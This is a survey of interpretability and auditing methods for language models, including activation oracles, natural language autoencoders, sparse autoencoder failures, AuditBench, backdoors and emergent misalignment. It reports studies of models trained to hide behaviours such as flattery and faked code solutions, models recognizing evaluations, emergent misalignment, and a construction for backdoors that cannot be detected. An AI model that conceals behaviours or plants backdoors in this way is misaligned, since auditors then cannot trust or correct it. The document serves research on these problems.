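Since at least 2024, researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle takes one or more vectors and a question about them, and answers in text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The prompt contains the question and a placeholder token for each vector. After the copy's second layer, they add the vector *v* to the placeholder's own activations *h*, rescaled to the same length:

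$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The copy then continues as usual and writes an answer. It learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions hidden from the oracle, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the task is to give the words just before or after the recorded activations. Karvonen and colleagues then used the oracle on models they had not trained it on. Twenty of these models each gave hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

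A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text. The second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector. The verbalizer's reward rises as the reconstruction gets closer to the original:

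$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

where *h* is the original vector, *z* the text and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction. The NLAs they evaluated accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The text is readable because of an earlier stage, in which the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and note what a language model might be tracking at the end of each. They then fine-tuned both copies on these notes. In early experiments without this stage, some verbalizers produced garbled text that still allowed better and better reconstructions. Finished NLAs also invent details, such as phrases that weren't in the input.

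These readers have a problem that a linear probe mostly avoids. Liu points out that a language model attached to another network can give fluent, accurate descriptions from its own knowledge, even when the network's activations contain little of the information. An oracle can also guess from the question it is asked, such as whether a model thinks the user is Russian. An NLA is not asked a question, which is one reason Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give its unprompted statements more weight.

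In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) changed the method for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. The original method reads one token at one layer, while theirs reads 28 layers at once, along with a weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens. In a short final phase of training, another model checks the verbalizer's claims about the text, and true claims are rewarded and false ones penalized. This reduced the false claims, but when they used the check throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every vector it describes, so applying it to each token of a long conversation would take too much compute. They therefore also trained a version that reads averages over as many as 256 tokens.

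### Changing an activation to see what happens

All of these methods produce claims about what a vector contains. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher changes the vector and watches the output. In steering, she adds a multiple of a feature's direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where *d* is the direction and α sets how hard to push. A negative α suppresses the feature. *Qwen-Scope* gives the example of a model that broke into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The Qwen team ranked the features active in the faulty answer, found a strong one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. With another feature, they pushed a story written in modern Chinese into a classical style.

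In ablation, the researcher removes information, often by replacing an activation with its average over many inputs. Arora and colleagues used this to test whether a set of neurons, called a circuit, accounts for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Let *m* be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. They calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{only the circuit intact}) - m(\text{nothing intact})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing intact})}$$

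Suppose *m* is 4 for the whole model, 0 with every neuron set to its average value, and 3.6 with only the circuit left intact. The faithfulness is then 0.9. A second test did the reverse, averaging the circuit's neurons and leaving the rest intact. If *m* fell to 0.4, the same formula would give 0.1, meaning the rest of the network could hardly do the task alone. A perfect circuit would score 1 on the first test and 0 on the second. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both scores.

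Researchers can also edit a description to change what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model had written anything, the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" in roughly half the attempts.

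A successful intervention is better evidence than a probe's score because it shows that the direction affects what the model does. But a strong push can also produce activations that never occur in normal use, and some of the couplets were nonsense. Pushing equally hard in a random direction helps show whether the effect is specific to the original direction. A failed intervention is harder to interpret. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the vector outright with the edited version, Opus 4.6 still wrote its usual rhyme. The plan may have been spread over several tokens, or it may have had its main effect at another layer.

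### What the public can use

An auditor with an open-weight model can often download these tools instead of training them. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes, in both the base and the chat versions. Its dictionaries have between about 16,000 and a million features. Its own weights outnumber those of the five models combined by more than 20 to one. It has full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, because doubling the number of layers quadruples the number of weights such a transcoder needs. Outside Google, Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, a much older model. The published figures show how widely the costs vary:

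| Source | Tool | Models it reads | Size or training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Autoencoders and transcoders | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights | Over 1 trillion weights; about 110 petabytes of stored data |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Autoencoders | Seven Qwen models, up to 35 billion weights | About 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer |
| Goodfire | Cross-layer transcoder | GPT-2 Small | 589,824 features; 100 million tokens of text |
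| Karvonen and colleagues | Activation oracles | Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 10 hours on one H100 chip; 90 hours on one H200 |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | NLA | Gemma 3 27B | 36 hours on 16 H100 chips, after the first stage |

A university group could afford an activation oracle, and perhaps an NLA for a mid-sized model, but not a project as large as Gemma Scope 2. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists other public transcoders for Llama and Qwen models, most under permissive licenses.

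People who don't want to run anything themselves can use Neuronpedia, an open-source website that hosts more than five terabytes of activations, labels and related data. Visitors can search over 50 million features and other vectors by description, or enter a text and see which ones activate. They can also steer models, draw attribution graphs for their own prompts, and read NLA descriptions. In October 2026 the site listed about 40 models, including Gemma 4, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and both sizes of Olmo 3, whose training corpus is also public. It did not list Inkling or Meta's Muse Spark Open, which are among the largest open-weight releases.

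Publicly released autoencoders can depend on training data that isn't public. The Qwen team trained its autoencoders on text from its own pre-training corpus, and McDougall and colleagues used text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's. An outsider can download and test these autoencoders but can't retrain them on the same text, though they could train new ones on public text and compare the two sets.

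### What closed developers publish

Companies that keep their weights secret publish methods and selected findings. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an autoencoder with 16 million features that OpenAI trained on activations from GPT-4. OpenAI released its code and autoencoders for open models, so outsiders could use the technique but couldn't examine GPT-4's internal representations.

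Anthropic did much the same with NLAs, releasing the training code and finished NLAs for several open models. An NLA for Claude consists of modified copies of Claude, so publishing one would reveal much of what the company protects by keeping the weights secret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, the descriptions indicated that Claude recognized an evaluation on 26% of the problems, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. To check these figures, an outsider would need Claude's activations, its NLA and the users' conversations.

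Some findings also depend on secret training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. An outsider could have noticed the wrong language in a chat, but could not have used the activations to trace the problem to the training data.

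Independent researchers can repeat the methods on open models, as Arora and colleagues did when they reproduced one of Anthropic's case studies on Llama. This supports the methods but can't confirm a particular claim about Claude. Even a claim about outputs can be hard to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It answered 42. They report that this experiment depends on particular sampling settings and does not appear to work through Anthropic's public interface.

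## How reliable those readings are in an audit

An auditor who runs these tools on a model's weights will always get a reading, but it may be wrong or leave out what matters. To test how reliable the tools are, some researchers have looked for faults in them, mostly in sparse autoencoders. Others have hidden a behavior in a model and measured whether the tools help someone find it.

### What an autoencoder leaves out

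An autoencoder's reconstruction never quite matches the original vector, and an auditor who reads only the features can't see what is missing. Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the missing part is not random noise, since a linear formula could predict about half of it, and more than 90% of its size, from the original activations. The other half contained fewer unlearned features than the predictable half, so a bigger dictionary might not recover it. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions made the model's next-token predictions worse, and the unpredictable half caused a proportionate share of that damage.

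The sparsity penalty causes a different problem. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", at a penalty of 2λ. But if the "lion" direction also includes the "begins with L" direction, the "lion" feature alone reconstructs the vector just as well at a penalty of λ. The general feature is then inactive on "lion". *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this feature absorption and finds more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders. An auditor who monitors a general deception feature could likewise miss a case where a more specific feature has absorbed it. Features also split, with one feature in a small dictionary becoming several in a larger one, so an auditor who finds one may not know about the rest.

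A direction can even be in the dictionary and never become active when its feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a toy network that represented 22 known features in vectors of eight numbers. A well-trained autoencoder had a matching direction for all 22 features, but two of these directions never responded to their feature. In a badly trained one, 17 never responded. This happens partly because a network may store two features as opposites, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The autoencoder can cover both with one direction, but feature strengths can't be negative, so it registers only one feature. Pushing the activations backward along that direction still changes the other, so an auditor could steer a feature that she can't detect.

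### Different runs, different dictionaries

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, which affect the dictionary it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in these starting numbers. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of them. For a much smaller model, the figure was 42%. Even across nine dictionaries for that model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in no other.

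Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to articles and other common words in legal and official text, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.91 out of 1, yet the second dictionary had no similar feature. So if an auditor finds no feature for a property, the model may still represent that property, and another run might have found a feature for it.

Follow-up work makes this less alarming. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing features that nearly always reappeared damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many features that almost never reappeared. The unstable features mostly responded to things like word fragments and punctuation.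 Together they covered much the same region of the activations in every run, which suggests that each run divides up the same information differently. A new dictionary built from the stable features of several runs reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

The model was small, and each dictionary had 16,384 features. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less with each other. Average effects can also mislead an auditor, because unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens and the trigger for a hidden behavior would be rare too.

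### Random baselines and simple probes

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations and whether its features have clear labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) tested whether high scores mean that it has found the right features. They made artificial vectors of 100 numbers by combining features from a known set of 3,200, about 20 at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features; one of them found three. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features per vector, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. However, Paulo and Belrose found that the features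 TopK learns are less consistent between runs than those of an older design.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with versions that had some parameters fixed at random values. The trained autoencoders scored 0.90 on how well labels predicted a feature's activity, against 0.87 for the partly random versions, and 0.72 against 0.69 on classifying texts. The partly random versions scored slightly higher on editing one fact without disturbing others, 0.73 against 0.72.

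The word "random" is too strong, however, because most of the closest scores came from a version whose directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from their random start, which leaves a lot of room for learning. With the directions completely fixed, one autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variation instead of 85%, and the editing score fell to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders. A convincing label or a successful edit is weak evidence until someone has checked how often a random dictionary produces one.

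Autoencoders don't always improve on simpler tools. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 9B for 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page. They simulated a user who tries several kinds of probe, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then scores it on new examples. Adding probes based on autoencoder features to the choices slightly lowered the average score, and didn't help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. Ordinary logistic regression did better than the autoencoder probes when some labels were wrong, and often when test examples differed from the training ones, for instance by being in another language. One autoencoder probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for objects and materials used in scientific experiments.

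All these tasks require the auditor to know what to look for and to have labeled examples. Autoencoders are attractive mainly because they might reveal something nobody thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested this by using the features to search the datasets for misleading patterns and poor-quality data. The features looked promising at first, but simpler methods gave similar results. This search did not look for hidden behavior in a model.

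### Information that the model does not use

Even an accurate probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. A model given a message from a doctor will probably encode "doctor" somewhere, whether or not this affects its advice.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found a clear case in small models that reason in vectors instead of words. Between the question and the answer, such a model computes several "latent thoughts", feeding each vector back in as the next input. Earlier researchers had decoded these vectors during a task that involves following links through a graph. They saw probabilities spread over several routes and then settle on the right one, and took this as evidence of a search. Aswal and colleagues got the same pattern from a control model without the feedback loop. They then deleted the latent thoughts and tested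 the models again:

| Model | Graph task, with and without thoughts | Arithmetic, with and without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |

The thoughts mattered for arithmetic but not for the graph task, where the decoded "search" had looked convincing. A model might find the answer another way when the thoughts are missing, so Aswal and colleagues also ran it on one question while inserting activations from another. On the graph task, inserting activations from the other question's prompt restored that question's answer, but inserting its thoughts had no effect.

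### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to find out which tools help an investigator who doesn't know what behavior is hidden in a model. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering every user, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that only appears to solve a problem. They taught the behavior through either sample conversations that showed it or 40,000 invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. The 14 behaviors and four combinations of training methods gave 56 models.

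The investigator was another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 setups it also had one other tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
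| Many answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the target's outputs. In each, a helper model writes varied prompts and collects the results. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, these tools did no better than chat.

Among the tools that use the model's internals, autoencoders and the logit lens added little on any type of model. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did better. The easiest targets were trained on documents and had the weaker concealment. On these, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With the stronger concealment, the tools averaged almost four points below chat. On the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment, no tool of any kind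 beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

One behavior was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting with the target, and no tool for reading the target's internals helped. But when another tool had the target write messages as the user, the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The target had reproduced something from its training data, which the investigator could see from the outputs alone.

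Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the investigation. The investigator often ignored its tools, and never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools could also distract it. Steering models toward honesty often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up those false leads. Sometimes it drew the wrong conclusion from the right clue. For the model that faked solutions to coding problems, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

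A stronger investigator might do better, since Haiku 4.5 is more than a year old. But the test was easy in other respects. The behaviors came from narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than behaviors that form gradually. The scoring also ignored wrong guesses, whereas nine false findings alongside one correct one would be a serious problem in a real audit.

### Pando

If a model will explain its own behavior when asked, a tool that reads its internals may seem useful even when it reveals nothing more than asking would. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate what such tools reveal from what asking reveals. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of the facts. Some copies learned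 to explain the true rule, some learned no explanation, and the rest learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated facts.

An investigator model saw ten decisions, along with one tool's output for the same ten, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. A second model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly:

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
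|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Attribution graphs | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanation was truthful, it was more useful than any internal tool. When the explanation was false or missing, only the two gradient methods reliably improved on the ten decisions alone. These methods measure how strongly each fact pushes the answer toward yes or no, and relevance patching refines the same idea.

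A model can contain decodable information that it doesn't use. Zhong and colleagues examined what determined the score that each method gave to a fact. Whether the fact belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation for relevance patching and about 2% for the logit lens. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which fact it was. The logit lens could show that the model had read the car's color, but not whether the color mattered to the decision.

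The gains from gradients were small. A simple program with no access to the internals took a majority vote among decision trees that fit the ten examples. It scored 77.1% with no explanation and 78.5% with a false one, almost as good as relevance patching, though it had the advantage of being designed for rules that are trees. With rules that used four facts, every method scored about 60%, not far above guessing. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours on 78 attempts to improve the investigator, but this added only one or two points.

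### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may raise these scores, but there are planted behaviors that no practical tool could find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount.

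One method of planting a backdoor works for any classifier. It adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input and changes the answer if it finds one. As long as nobody can forge signatures, a tester without the key can't find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This guarantee covers only black-box testing, so someone who reads the weights might notice the check.

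Another construction withstands white-box inspection, but only for certain simple models. The main one, called random Fourier features, has hidden units that compute cos(2π(*w*·*x* + *b*)), where *x* is the input and *w* and *b* are random. Training adjusts only how the units' outputs combine into a score. The dishonest company picks a secret small shift *s* and draws each *w* so that *w*·*s* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Then

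$$\cos\big(2\pi(w\cdot(x+s)+b)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(w\cdot x+b)\big)$$

for every unit, since half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine. Adding *s* to any input therefore reverses the score and flips the decision. To anyone who doesn't know *s*, the values of *w* look like ordinary random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data. The company used the right data and algorithm and tampered only with the random numbers. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues require that a fully auditable model be reproducible bit for bit, but reproducing this one would copy the backdoor without revealing it, unless the auditor could also check where the random numbers came from. One remedy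 is for the auditor to supply the random numbers.

The white-box proof covers random Fourier features and a similar network with one hidden layer, not transformers, so it does not show that backdoors in language models are undetectable. It also concerns backdoors planted deliberately, not behaviors a model learns by accident.

The backdoor proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new attack on lattice cryptography found by an internal Claude model. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack needs a quantum computer and works on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its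 other results strengthen the case that those are secure. The proof relies on unstructured lattices, so the attack does not affect it. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have found other cryptographic weaknesses. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether those affect any of the assumptions.

The proof also holds despite the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. That hypothesis held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. The backdoor proof needs only the weaker assumption that the problems it relies on have no efficient algorithm, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be far from efficient. The proof for the other network, for example, assumes that it is hard to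 find a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network. Computer scientists have long known a method for this that is much faster than exponential but still not efficient. If someone did find an efficient algorithm for one of these problems, auditors could hope to detect the backdoor.

### Combining tools and agreeing on standards

Auditors can combine tools, and the AuditBench results suggest that different tools catch different behaviors. Investigators with Petri's transcripts identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. Chat did better at identifying a concern with animal welfare, with 60 runs against 37. If the two methods failed independently, running both would catch the first behavior about 74% of the time and the second about 97%, but failures often coincide. Training a model more thoroughly to conceal a behavior made nearly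 all the tools less effective. Adding tools would therefore help least with well-concealed behaviors, which are the ones auditors most need help finding, and each tool also adds false leads.

With shared standards, auditors could at least tell which readings deserve trust. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study later showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose guidelines that researchers would keep revising in public. Anyone who claims to have found a mechanism would repeat the method on a random model, report the cases where it fails, and intervene on the activations to confirm that the mechanism has an effect. These guidelines would have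 caught several of the problems above, but Lan and colleagues have not yet tried them out.

Erramilli (2026) argues in *ObserverBench* that a standard should also test the decisions people make with a reading. The benchmark fixes the model, what a tool may read and which actions the tool may trigger, then measures the resulting harm. In one task, a monitor separated forbidden requests from permitted ones perfectly but chose poorly which ones to stop. It could act on only a limited number and did not consider how harmful each one was.

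### Models built to be readable

Developers could also design models to be readable from the start. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) proposes that a model should pass its computation through several checkpoints that people can understand. A customer-service system, for example, might have to state a refund amount as an explicit value before continuing, so that a person or program could inspect or correct it. Later steps would depend on the stated value, so the auditor would know that the model uses it. The steps between checkpoints would remain as hard to read as before. Yang acknowledges that nobody has built a symbolic system broad enough for a general-purpose language model.

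Yang argues against making every part of a model readable because this would reduce how much the model can represent. Without superposition, a vector could hold no more concepts than it has numbers. Yang does not measure how much worse a fully readable model would perform.

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks became small enough for people to follow, but making the weights sparser also made the models less capable. Larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of what current models have.

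## What a model learns that its data do not show

The internals of large models are hard to read, so an auditor might try to predict a model's behavior from its training data instead. This works only if the model learns roughly what a careful reader of the data would expect. Experiments since 2024 have found several ways in which a model can learn something else.

### Broad changes from narrow data

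In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued for enslaving humans. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the conversation framed as educational. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the model supplied the flawed code, as well as on the flaws themselves.

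Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on either kind of wrong answer, but not when trained on the correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers, which a reader is more likely to miss, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

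Screening training data does not necessarily prevent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on bad medical, legal or security advice. The advice came from an existing dataset whose creators had already removed openly harmful answers and any that safety classifiers flagged. After fine-tuning, 16.67% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When the models were trained on good advice in the same fields, the rate never exceeded 0.42%.

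Wang and colleagues think this kind of fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned to portray during pre-training. They compared the model's sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning and found ten of 2.1 million that strongly controlled misalignment. They called the most effective one a "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o along this feature made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment.

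Vetter and colleagues found similar features in the open-weight models. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one of them produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than any fine-tuning had. They searched a million web documents and found that the ones that most activated such features were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on them did. An auditor therefore can't judge a document's effect from its subject alone, because its format or machine-written phrasing also seems to matter.

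The persona explanation does not explain why the model doesn't learn to give bad advice in only one field. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn this narrower behavior, but only if training includes an extra term that penalizes broader changes. Ordinary training favors the broader behavior because it has a lower loss on the training data and better withstands small disturbances to the model. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* adds that the effect also depends on the dataset's structure and how difficult its tasks are for the model. The same harmful examples could therefore affect different models differently.

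Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to reverse the misalignment caused by training a model on insecure code. But in other experiments, models repaired with harmless data could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original harmful examples. An auditor who didn't know about those examples might never write such a prompt.

### Facts that no document states

A model can also piece together a fact from many documents, none of which states it. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. A single distance, such as 344 kilometers from London, puts the unknown city on a circle. Adding a distance of 1,053 kilometers from Madrid narrows this to two points, and 878 kilometers from Berlin leaves only Paris. The fine-tuned model could name the city as Paris and answer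 questions about it, although no training example had identified it. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

The inferred fact can be about the model's own role. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with 208 bird names from an 1838 book by John James Audubon, all now out of use. Each training example asked for a bird species and gave one of these names, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk", as the answer. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4.1 answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models. A reader who saw a few of the examples might notice some odd bird names, but would have little reason to expect the model to discuss anything else differently.

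Something similar may happen in pre-training. Sindlinger and colleagues' small model got many facts right without the sentences it could have learned them from, though it may have guessed some of them. So a model may still be able to state a dangerous fact even if an auditor confirms that no document in its training corpus states it.

### Traits carried by numbers

The bird names at least had something to do with the nineteenth century. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data have no visible connection to what the model learns from them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual experiment:

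1. Researchers instruct a model, called the teacher, to love an animal, such as cats. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 examples.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, called the student, on these examples, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

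The student often names the teacher's animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments with an open-weight Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that control students, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, hardly moved toward the trait internally.

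A person could not learn to read the numbers as a code. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect. The effect also usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. For example, Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Blank and colleagues explain both findings in terms of steering. Telling a model to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding a certain direction, called a steering vector, to its activations. This shift also slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student trained on those numbers can fit them better by learning the same shift, which also makes it prefer cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers, students no longer picked up the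 preference. Another model represents cats by a different direction, so the same numbers don't push it toward cats.

### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also ran a version without language. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes how they trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. The network had extra outputs that they did not train for any purpose. A student with the same starting weights then learned to copy only these extra outputs, on images of random noise. Afterward, the student could recognize digits even though it had not trained on any images of them.

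A theorem helps to explain this. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, state it, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the inputs are. A simplified derivation takes only a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights, where Δ is small. On a given input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

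$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this movement with the teacher's is

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction from the teacher. It moves at least partly in the same direction unless the teacher's training left its outputs on that input unchanged.

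Suppose two models, a teacher and a student, each have two weights and output the sum of those weights. Both start at (0, 0), and training on some task moves the teacher to (0.1, 0.2). The teacher now outputs 0.3, while the student still outputs 0. The student is then trained to match the teacher's output. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step moves the student to (0.03, 0.03). The student's weights are now closer to the teacher's, even though the student received no information about the teacher's task.

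The derivation fails if the models start from different weights. The difference between their outputs would then mostly reflect their starting weights rather than Δ, and a weight in the same position could have a different function in each network.

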